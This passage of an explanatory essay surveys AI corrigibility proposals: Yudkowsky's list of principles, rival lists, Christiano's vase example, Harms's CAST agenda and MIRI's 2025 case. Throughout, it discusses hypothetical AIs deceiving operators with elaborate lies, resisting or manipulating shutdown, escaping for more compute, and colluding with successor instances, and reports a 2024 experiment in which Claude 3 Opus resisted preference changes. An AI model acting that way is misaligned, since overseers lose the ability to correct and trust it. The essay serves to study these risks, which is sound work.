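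Engineering could answer part of this objection. A physical button doesn't require the Thing to interpret a sentence, and designers could build the operators' concepts into the machine so that its plans were readable without it having to model the reader. They could also decide in advance which steps people would take over. None of this would help if an operator had to explain, in ordinary language, a correction that the designers had not anticipated.

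A narrower ban would cover only adversarial minds. Yudkowsky treats these as the main danger and the ban on all minds as a convenient way to include them. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* proposes a first AI that doesn't think about aliens, since no known task for a limited AI requires it to. This would block the attack from the simulation and still let the Thing understand its operators. Because nobody has seen any aliens, leaving them out should not affect its other beliefs much. Its makers would still have to keep it away from questions that an advanced AI would naturally consider, such as why we see no aliens.

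Harms could imagine a version of behaviorism that only banned detailed models of enemies, but he expected Yudkowsky to reject it because the full ban is also meant to stop the Thing from scheming around its operators. The narrower ban gives up that protection. *Thoughts on Human Models* argues that an AI that can predict people accurately is close to one that can manipulate them. An operator can also become an adversary, for example by deciding to cancel a plan that the Thing rates highly. Arbital suggests a compromise in which the AI understands some of its programmers' intentions but not enough to manipulate them. That would meet Harms's objection if someone could find the right limit, but Arbital doesn't explain how.

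### Design-space anti-optimization separation

The Basement would not give the Thing its makers' true values even if it could. A machine that contains an exact description of what people value also contains a description of what they would hate most, and only its goal would have to change for it to pursue that outcome. The principle is to keep the Thing's design far from any design that would bring that outcome about.

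Suppose the true utility function gives 100 to a flourishing world, 0 to a dead one and −100 to one in which everyone suffers forever. If an error reverses the sign, endless suffering scores 100 and becomes the machine's goal. If a Thing instead gets 1 for deflecting a comet and 0 for failing, the same error would lead it to make sure the comet hit. That would also be disastrous, but the Thing would have no reason to keep people alive and torture them.

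Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk* also distinguishes human extinction from fates worse than death. An AI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that could destroy it. But most simple goals that go wrong merely kill everyone. Far fewer lead to a worse fate, so designers can hope to stay well away from those that do.

Blackmail is the other danger. Someone who wants to control an AI that holds its makers' true values can threaten to do whatever is worst by those values. If the AI gives in to threats, others have a reason to make them, and perhaps to carry them out. An AI that doesn't know what people dread most is harder to threaten this way.

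Designers could try a decoy, a rule that the worst possible event is the appearance of a certain meaningless number on a piece of paper. An AI whose utility function had its sign reversed would then fill the universe with paper, and a blackmailer would threaten to print the number. But the AI might notice that anyone would print the number only because its utility function named it, which would give it a reason to leave the rule out of its successor. Arbital instead recommends never representing human values in full, and giving death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad".

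One drawback, as a reader pointed out, is that an AI that can't distinguish extinction from something worse will have no preference between them if it has to cause one. Another reader doubted that an AI could learn what people value without learning what they don't. To learn that someone values being free of pain, for example, it has to compare that with being in pain. This is less of a problem for the Thing, which only has to learn about its task, than for an AI meant to learn human values in general.

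Udell's final passage describes what can happen in the story when a powerful being has almost human values. Pharasma is the goddess whose rules decide which of the dead go to Hell. Keltham guesses that people in an earlier universe, where trading in souls was almost always evil and was punished with prison, tried to build a being that shared their ideas of good and evil. The being learned to punish evildoers, as defined by written rules, by sending them somewhere they didn't like. It then applied this everywhere without caring about the reasons.

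Asmodeus, the god of Hell, could exploit the rule. People who used a currency backed by souls counted as evil even if they meant no harm and didn't understand what they were doing. Keltham wishes Pharasma had been completely inhuman, because then she would have made strange shapes with her resources instead of hurting people. If he built a god, he would give it a narrow problem and not try to copy his values into it.

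Pharasma's values are distorted, not reversed, so the passage supports a broader warning than the one about sign errors. The passage doesn't show that every small mistake in an AI's values would produce something like Hell. A slight error spread evenly over all outcomes might do little harm. The danger is greater if the AI badly overrates a few outcomes, because it will then seek them out.

Harms agreed with the principle but noted that it assumes an explicit utility calculation, and that a stray cosmic ray could flip the calculation's sign. He would prefer a more robust structure.

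### Principles that assume parts designers can set

Harms similarly criticized the 2015 paper on corrigibility for treating an AI's utility function as a piece of the program that its makers can edit, as they might in an older system built from explicit rules. A modern neural network is a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the network's outputs score well. It may behave as if it had preferences, but its makers can't find a line in it that states them.

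Several other principles have the same problem. Bounded utilities and probabilities require a scale and a floor that designers can set. Taskishness and mild optimization need a limit on every internal search, and the impact penalty has to be part of a calculation that compares plans. Whitelisting and domaining assume that designers can draw boundaries between subjects, but a trained network may use the same numbers for many subjects. Legibility is difficult because training doesn't require a network to store its knowledge in human concepts.

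Developers can apply some principles from outside the network. They can use separate copies for separate stages, train another model as the questioner, leave certain steps to people and stop a run after five minutes. These measures control how the network is used, but they don't ensure that its internal reasoning follows the same limits.

Behaviorism is especially hard to reconcile with current methods, because language models learn from text that people wrote. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of people. The paper acknowledges that such an AI might be harder to put to use, and that modeling humans may be the best way to do some tasks well.

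Sign errors can still occur in trained systems, because the training program has an explicit objective even if the finished network does not. While OpenAI was training its early language model GPT-2 on human preferences, a bug reversed the objective. The model still produced coherent text, but it learned to write the worst text it could by the standard it was supposed to meet. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

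## The rejected sixteenth principle and the dispute over lists

Most of the first fifteen principles guard against failures somebody has already thought of. The sixteenth, the hard problem of corrigibility, is about whether an AI could supply the safeguards its designers forgot.

### The hard problem of corrigibility

In the passage Udell reprinted, the Thing would understand corrigibility as one compact idea. It would imagine people building a machine that thinks faster than they do, in ways they find hard to follow, and work out what those people would want from it. If its operators had never thought of abortability, it could invent the idea for them. It would also need to know when to hold back, because constantly surprising its operators with new safety measures wouldn't help them much.

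Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes the attitude such a machine would need. The makers of an AI see it as unfinished and possibly flawed, so they want it to ask before it does anything large or strange. Yudkowsky wants the AI to see itself the same way. If it calculates that a plan is extraordinarily good, it should suspect the calculation and show it to its makers. It should be just as wary of a calculation that predicts how they would correct it.

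Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude. Suppose a broom thinks there is a 90% chance that its makers would like the workshop flooded, worth 10, and a 10% chance that they would hate it, worth −20. Flooding has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7, and doing nothing has 0, so the broom floods the workshop without asking. Telling it that the right answer depends on its makers could be worse. A sufficiently advanced broom would take them apart to learn everything about them, update its beliefs and carry on. Yudkowsky wants something closer to humility, where the broom allows that its whole formula for learning from people may be wrong, and so leaves them able to watch and correct it. He doesn't know how to express this kind of doubt mathematically.

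He finds the problem interesting because the answer might be simple. Human values are full of detail that only humans care about, but aliens building an AI might want the same deference from it, and so might an AI building another AI. One way to teach the idea would be to have an AI imagine that it is building a smaller AI and is likely to make mistakes, then ask how it would want the smaller AI to behave.

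The Basement would still leave this principle out of a machine that it had to build quickly. The principle is much harder to define than the others on the list. According to the story, anyone who could build something so deep and trust it should instead build something closer to the Light, dath ilan's name for its ideal of the good. This argument assumes that the two projects are about equally difficult. If corrigibility has a simple core and human values don't, a civilization in a hurry might be able to give a machine corrigibility but not human values.

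Yudkowsky was less strict on Arbital. He worried that an AI might seem corrigible while less intelligent than people, then reconsider the same principle when it became more intelligent and do something nobody had foreseen. So he didn't want to rely on the general idea without particular safeguards, such as a suspend button and conservative planning, but thought it might serve as "a second line of defense".

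As a second line of defense, the sixteenth principle is useful only if it doesn't weaken the first, and it might. An AI that imagines what its operators would want is modeling minds, which behaviorism forbids. If it does so while designing a tool, it also violates domaining. The Basement doesn't give this as a reason for rejecting the principle, but it is a good one for a machine that depends on those other principles.

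### Yudkowsky's challenge

The public challenge to write a better list grew out of an argument about *AGI Ruin*. The top-rated comment on that essay claimed that many other people could have written one like it, and someone asked Yudkowsky why he hadn't challenged them to try. In *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he replied that he didn't really believe in such tests, because he would fail many that other people had designed around what they found easy. He issued the challenge anyway and gave entrants about a day. One commenter said that the people best able to write such a list were probably busy.

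Commenters questioned Yudkowsky's claim to have invented nearly every principle of this kind. One credited myopia to Christiano, and another doubted that Yudkowsky was the first to propose anything as simple as low impact. Yudkowsky had already said that such corrections wouldn't give him much hope, because ideas like low impact are easy to propose and hard to make work. That is a fair point, but it also makes it less important whether he proposed them first.

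Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, readily agreed that Yudkowsky was better than anyone at writing glowfic about alignment. But he objected to what he took to be the larger claim, that nobody else could come up with such principles, and wrote fifteen of his own in about 40 minutes. The contest could not really settle whether others could, because Yudkowsky's post had already named quantilization, myopia, low impact and shutdownability, and his earlier writing was public. An entry that resembled his list was therefore not necessarily independent.

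### The rival lists

Kulveit's list, like Yudkowsky's, includes myopia, settling for adequate results, and keeping the AI's reasoning readable. Many of his additions are incentives. The AI would lose utility for acquiring resources, which he would measure by how much its own state reveals about distant parts of the world. If an AI is mining an asteroid, for example, someone who knows the AI's state can predict a lot about the asteroid. The AI would also lose a little utility for every bit that flipped inside the machine, which would discourage long chains of reasoning. Small, fast watchdog systems outside the AI would react to unusual behavior.

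His strangest item is an AI whose final goal is to stop existing and whose simplest way to do so is to finish its task. A commenter objected that a powerful AI might prefer to destroy the world so that nobody could rebuild it. Another compared the AI to a good teacher, who works toward no longer being needed. That reading is more sympathetic, but wanting only to stop existing would not make the AI care what happened to the people it helped.

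Several of Kulveit's items also conflict with Yudkowsky's. Kulveit would check the AI's plans against models of human approval, ethics and law, whereas Yudkowsky's behaviorism principle keeps models of people out of the machine and his anti-optimization principle keeps out their values. Kulveit would also leave the AI unsure whether it was in a simulation, so that it would behave as if people might be testing it. Yudkowsky's hostile aliens exploit that uncertainty. None of Kulveit's five groups of safeguards directly requires the AI to accept a shutdown.

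John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, started from the purpose of corrigibility, which he took to be failing safely and perhaps getting more than one try. His system would stop at any sign of trouble and explain the error as clearly as possible. He also warned that his principles were guides for designers, and that some would be dangerous as goals for the machine. An AI with the goal of keeping its impact low, for example, might let a cancer patient die.

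Wentworth's main principle is locality. The AI should not affect, reason about or optimize anything outside a small region of space and time that excludes its users, other people and its own hardware. This covers much of what Yudkowsky divides among taskishness, low impact, behaviorism and domaining. The principle conflicts with itself, because an AI can't avoid accidental effects outside the region without thinking about what is there. Yudkowsky would leave that thinking to a separate questioner. Wentworth would choose problems where the conflict doesn't arise, and have the system report an error if it did.

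His other two headings are understandability and feedback. The AI should reason in human concepts, plan no more than it needs to, and accept correction even when it contradicts what the AI thought it was doing. Wentworth noticed that if designers keep changing a system until it stops reporting errors, they may end up with one whose failures are merely harder to see. Yudkowsky's list doesn't mention this danger. Wentworth expected people to learn from the errors of a system built to his principles, but he also expected it to do nothing directly useful at first, which the Basement could hardly accept with a comet on the way.

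Lauro Langosco's list is closer to Yudkowsky's. It includes shutdown, few side effects, short-term goals, adequate results and very little modeling of other minds. The AI would follow the common-sense meaning of its instructions instead of inferring what its operators really wanted. It would also refuse to cooperate with past, future or duplicate versions of itself unless its operators intended this.

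Another entry, written as a comic sales pitch, shows why that refusal matters. Maggie is an AI that cares only about this week. She realizes that next week's model will reason as she does and that both will do better if they help each other, so she starts working for next week too and kills her owner. Under Yudkowsky's myopia principle, each instance should look no further than its own stage, but the principle doesn't explicitly address bargains of this kind. Behaviorism would prevent this one if it stopped Maggie from modeling her successor.

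Langosco also comes closest to the sixteenth principle. His AI would think about itself as its operators do, as a machine whose goals are probably wrong in some way. If it found a flaw in its design or a way to become more corrigible, it would pause and tell them. This is safer than letting the machine add the missing safeguard itself, because the operators decide how to respond.

The weakness of Langosco's list is that many items, such as "It doesn't deceive or manipulate you," describe good behavior without explaining how to produce it. One commenter suggested that a principle in Yudkowsky's sense must be something people can design into a machine. Yudkowsky's own list doesn't always meet that standard, since he can't define low impact mathematically either. But it includes two concerns that all three rival lists omit: the machine should have no qualia, and its design should be far from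 one that would pursue what people hate most.

Another entry proposed reversibility, which Harms later noted was missing from Yudkowsky's list. In its example, a robot that has to put a strawberry on the bottom plate of a stack should move the other plates aside rather than smash them, because smashing them is hard to undo. A reply pointed out that people would give the careful robot more work, so it might end up changing the world more than one that smashed the plates.

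Another commenter focused on safeguards outside the AI, such as hardware that prevents it from rewriting its own code, human approval of all network traffic and an automatic power cut. People would review its plans as they would a contractor's. The reply was that a contractor has to think before submitting a plan, and that an AI trying to produce a good plan has a reason to escape and get more computing power before anyone has a plan to review.

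Thomas Kwa wrote in the comments on Udell's post that Yudkowsky's list had at first seemed much less fundamental than *AGI Ruin*. He had thought that it differed from Kulveit's and Wentworth's attempts mostly in taste, as Christiano had predicted. After talking to Yudkowsky, Kwa better understood the thinking behind the list and called it "pretty good and non-arbitrary", though still with a large element of taste. He didn't explain what had changed his mind, so other readers can't easily judge the revision.

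### Whether corrigibility is one idea

Wentworth ended his entry by saying that he didn't know what concept Yudkowsky meant by "corrigibility", and wasn't sure there was one. He thought the term might refer to a collection of separate properties that make a strong AI less likely to kill everyone at its first failure. If so, designers have to find every important property themselves, because an AI with most of them has no particular reason to develop the rest.

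Christiano thought that a list of properties was the wrong place to start. He wanted to know what makes a system corrigible, and argued that corrigible and incorrigible behavior differ in kind. Suppose a cleaner accidentally breaks a valuable vase. The cleaner could:

1. tell the owner;
2. clean up the pieces and not mention it;
3. make a weak attempt to hide the evidence, and deny knowing anything about it;
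4. buy a matching vase and invent an elaborate set of lies.

The owner might rate the first three 8, 5 and 2. But the fourth could get a 10, because the owner sees an intact vase and a clean house. Good ratings therefore go to two separate groups of behavior, one in which the owner understands what happened and one in which the deception succeeds. Small deceptions fall between the groups and get poor ratings, because people notice them and try to regain control.

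Christiano called such a boundary "crisp", because it doesn't depend on exactly where anyone draws the line. He expected a system that could already predict which actions people would rate highly to be able to learn the distinction fairly quickly. The details of good behavior still depend on human values (some owners, for example, would rather not hear about a broken vase), but he thought these details would not change which group a behavior belonged to.

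A commenter asked whether the groups would stay separate in the real world, where an AI has far more than four options. Christiano admitted that he couldn't define a space of behaviors in which they were disconnected, and said that if anyone could, the problem would probably be solved. His claim was about the different reasons for the high ratings. Another commenter didn't see how a band of poor ratings would stop a powerful AI from crossing it. Training that rewards high ratings favors the perfect lie, as the 10 in the example shows, and an AI capable of telling that lie could skip the clumsy ones. Christiano didn't claim to know a robust way to prevent this. He preferred to work on getting AIs to report honestly what they know, which he expected to involve much the same difficulties.

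Harms goes further than Christiano. He thinks one fairly simple idea produces obedience, conservatism, openness, low impact and willingness to be shut down. He says a corrigible AI treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on giving its "principal", the person or group it serves, the power to fix its flaws. He is encouraged by Yudkowsky's page on the hard problem but dislikes how it describes the solution. Yudkowsky's AI defers because it believes it is incomplete. Harms objects that it might form its own idea of what counts as an error, conclude that its makers are mistaken, and stop them from spoiling their earlier work. He would make the relationship with the principal the AI's goal.

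### Corrigibility as the only goal

Harms set out this proposal in 2024 as Corrigibility as Singular Target, or CAST. He works at MIRI, but the agenda is his own. CAST gives an AI only one goal, mainly because any other goal would give it a motive to resist correction. An AI that wants to cure diseases and also to be corrigible may resist its operators if it calculates that they will slow down the cures. If it wants only to be corrigible, it cures diseases because its operators ask it to, and stops when they ask it to stop. Harms would therefore use properties like those on Yudkowsky's list to test an AI, but he would not train for them as separate goals. Yudkowsky wanted both the general idea and the particular safeguards.

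CAST also relies on the hope that an almost corrigible AI can be repaired. An AI that is slightly wrong about human values will defend its mistake, but one that is slightly wrong about corrigibility may still help people find the mistake. Harms and Christiano both compare this to a ball that rolls toward the bottom of a basin from anywhere inside it. A 2025 version applies the proposal to foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many uses, and describes the result as a tool with no independent goals.

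Harms also tried to express corrigibility as a formula, and in 2025 he announced that the formula would reward an AI for ruining the universe. It measures a person's power by how much better the world becomes, according to some set of values, when the person acts on those values and not on others. In his simplified version:

power = average of [*v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*)) − *v*(*f*(*v*′, *v*′))]

Here *v* and *v*′ are two sets of values picked at random, and *f* is the world the AI brings about, given the person's real values (listed first) and the values their actions express (listed second). That world is then scored using *v*.

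Suppose the person is equally likely to want tea or coffee. The drink that *v* favors scores 1, the other drink scores 0 and a ruined world scores −100. An obedient AI always serves what the person asks for, so the first term is 1. The second averages 0.5, because *v*′ matches *v* half the time. The obedient AI's total is 0.5.

Suppose an AI obeys when the request conflicts with the person's real values but ruins the world when the two agree. The request and the values always agree in the second term, so that term is −100. They agree half the time in the first term, which gives an average of (1 − 100)/2 = −49.5. The total is −49.5 + 100 = 50.5, about a hundred times the obedient AI's score. People normally ask for what they want, so in practice this AI would ruin the world.

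Dropping the second term removes this incentive, but Harms thought the AI might then gather power whenever an instruction was ambiguous. He recommended keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale, and called the episode very weak evidence that sign errors could lead to terrible suffering. The episode is somewhat better evidence for the Basement's caution about elegant general principles. Harms had warned readers not to trust his mathematics, but no reader seems to have noticed the fault before he did.

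Harms also lost some confidence in the basin. An AI may behave almost perfectly corrigibly while its design is far from one that could be perfectly corrigible, so the last improvement might require an almost entirely new mind. Developers may also run out of errors to learn from. A mechanic can adjust a grinding engine until the noise stops, then drive the car to find out whether the fault is gone, but testing a powerful AI this way could cause a catastrophe. Jeremy Gillen, who persuaded Harms of the problem with the basin, later argued with him in Doom Debates' *AI Corrigibility Debate*. The host summed up Harms's agenda as the least bad thing a company like Anthropic could do. Harms still considers CAST a better target than human values, though he would prefer that nobody build such an AI yet.

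### MIRI's case in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Its online resources, which Raemon excerpted in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, call corrigibility "anti-natural". The argument, essentially the same as in *AGI Ruin*, is that an AI that is good at getting around obstacles will also get around its operators' restrictions. The resources add that training may produce a habit that resembles corrigibility in tests but diverges from it once the AI is more capable.

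The resources also describe MIRI's failed search for a workable shutdown button in more detail. For example, giving working and shutting down equal utility helps only until the AI has a setback. If both options are worth 10 and an accident reduces working to 6, the AI has an incentive to get the button pressed. An International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist took part in MIRI's workshops on such puzzles. According to the resources, though, the world has put far less effort into the problem than into string theory.

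MIRI used its puzzles to learn what a stable, correctable mind would look like, so that developers would know what to train for. It did not expect real AIs to be as simple as the puzzles. Similarly, someone who knows a few sums, such as 2 + 7 = 9, but has no general idea of addition will struggle to design lessons on it or test whether a student has understood. The resources conclude that corrigibility may matter in the long run but is not a realistic option for today's companies.

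Harms accepts that the pull away from corrigibility exists, but he doesn't know whether it is stronger than the pull toward it and doesn't see why Yudkowsky and Soares are so sure. Their argument is strongest for an AI that already has some other goal. If an AI's only goal is to be corrigible, helping its operators correct it serves that goal. But it is hard to know whether training has produced such an AI, because one with a different goal could behave the same way during tests to avoid being changed.

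A reader of *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important (IABIED Resources)* objected that the predicted resistance to shutdown should already have appeared. Arbital had expected an AI to start looking for ways to avoid shutdown once it understood that it ran on a computer and could not act after someone turned it off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, seemed to understand this, but the reader doubted that anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to prevent its retirement. This is evidence against Arbital's threshold, but weaker evidence against the prediction for much more capable systems. The online resources also cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences.

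In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith is less worried than Yudkowsky and Soares, especially about AIs of intermediate capability. His approach to safety involves controlling an AI's options as well as its motivations. This resembles the reasoning behind a Thing, which needs to be capable enough for one job and can be denied most other options.

Harms told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in late 2025 that effectively nobody was working on corrigibility full-time, and that the idea needed experiments. The 2026 tests of stop requests measure one corrigible behavior at a time, so they can't show whether a single idea underlies all corrigible behaviors. A more direct test would train a model on some of these behaviors, such as accepting shutdown and reporting its mistakes, and then check whether it also showed others it wasn't trained on.
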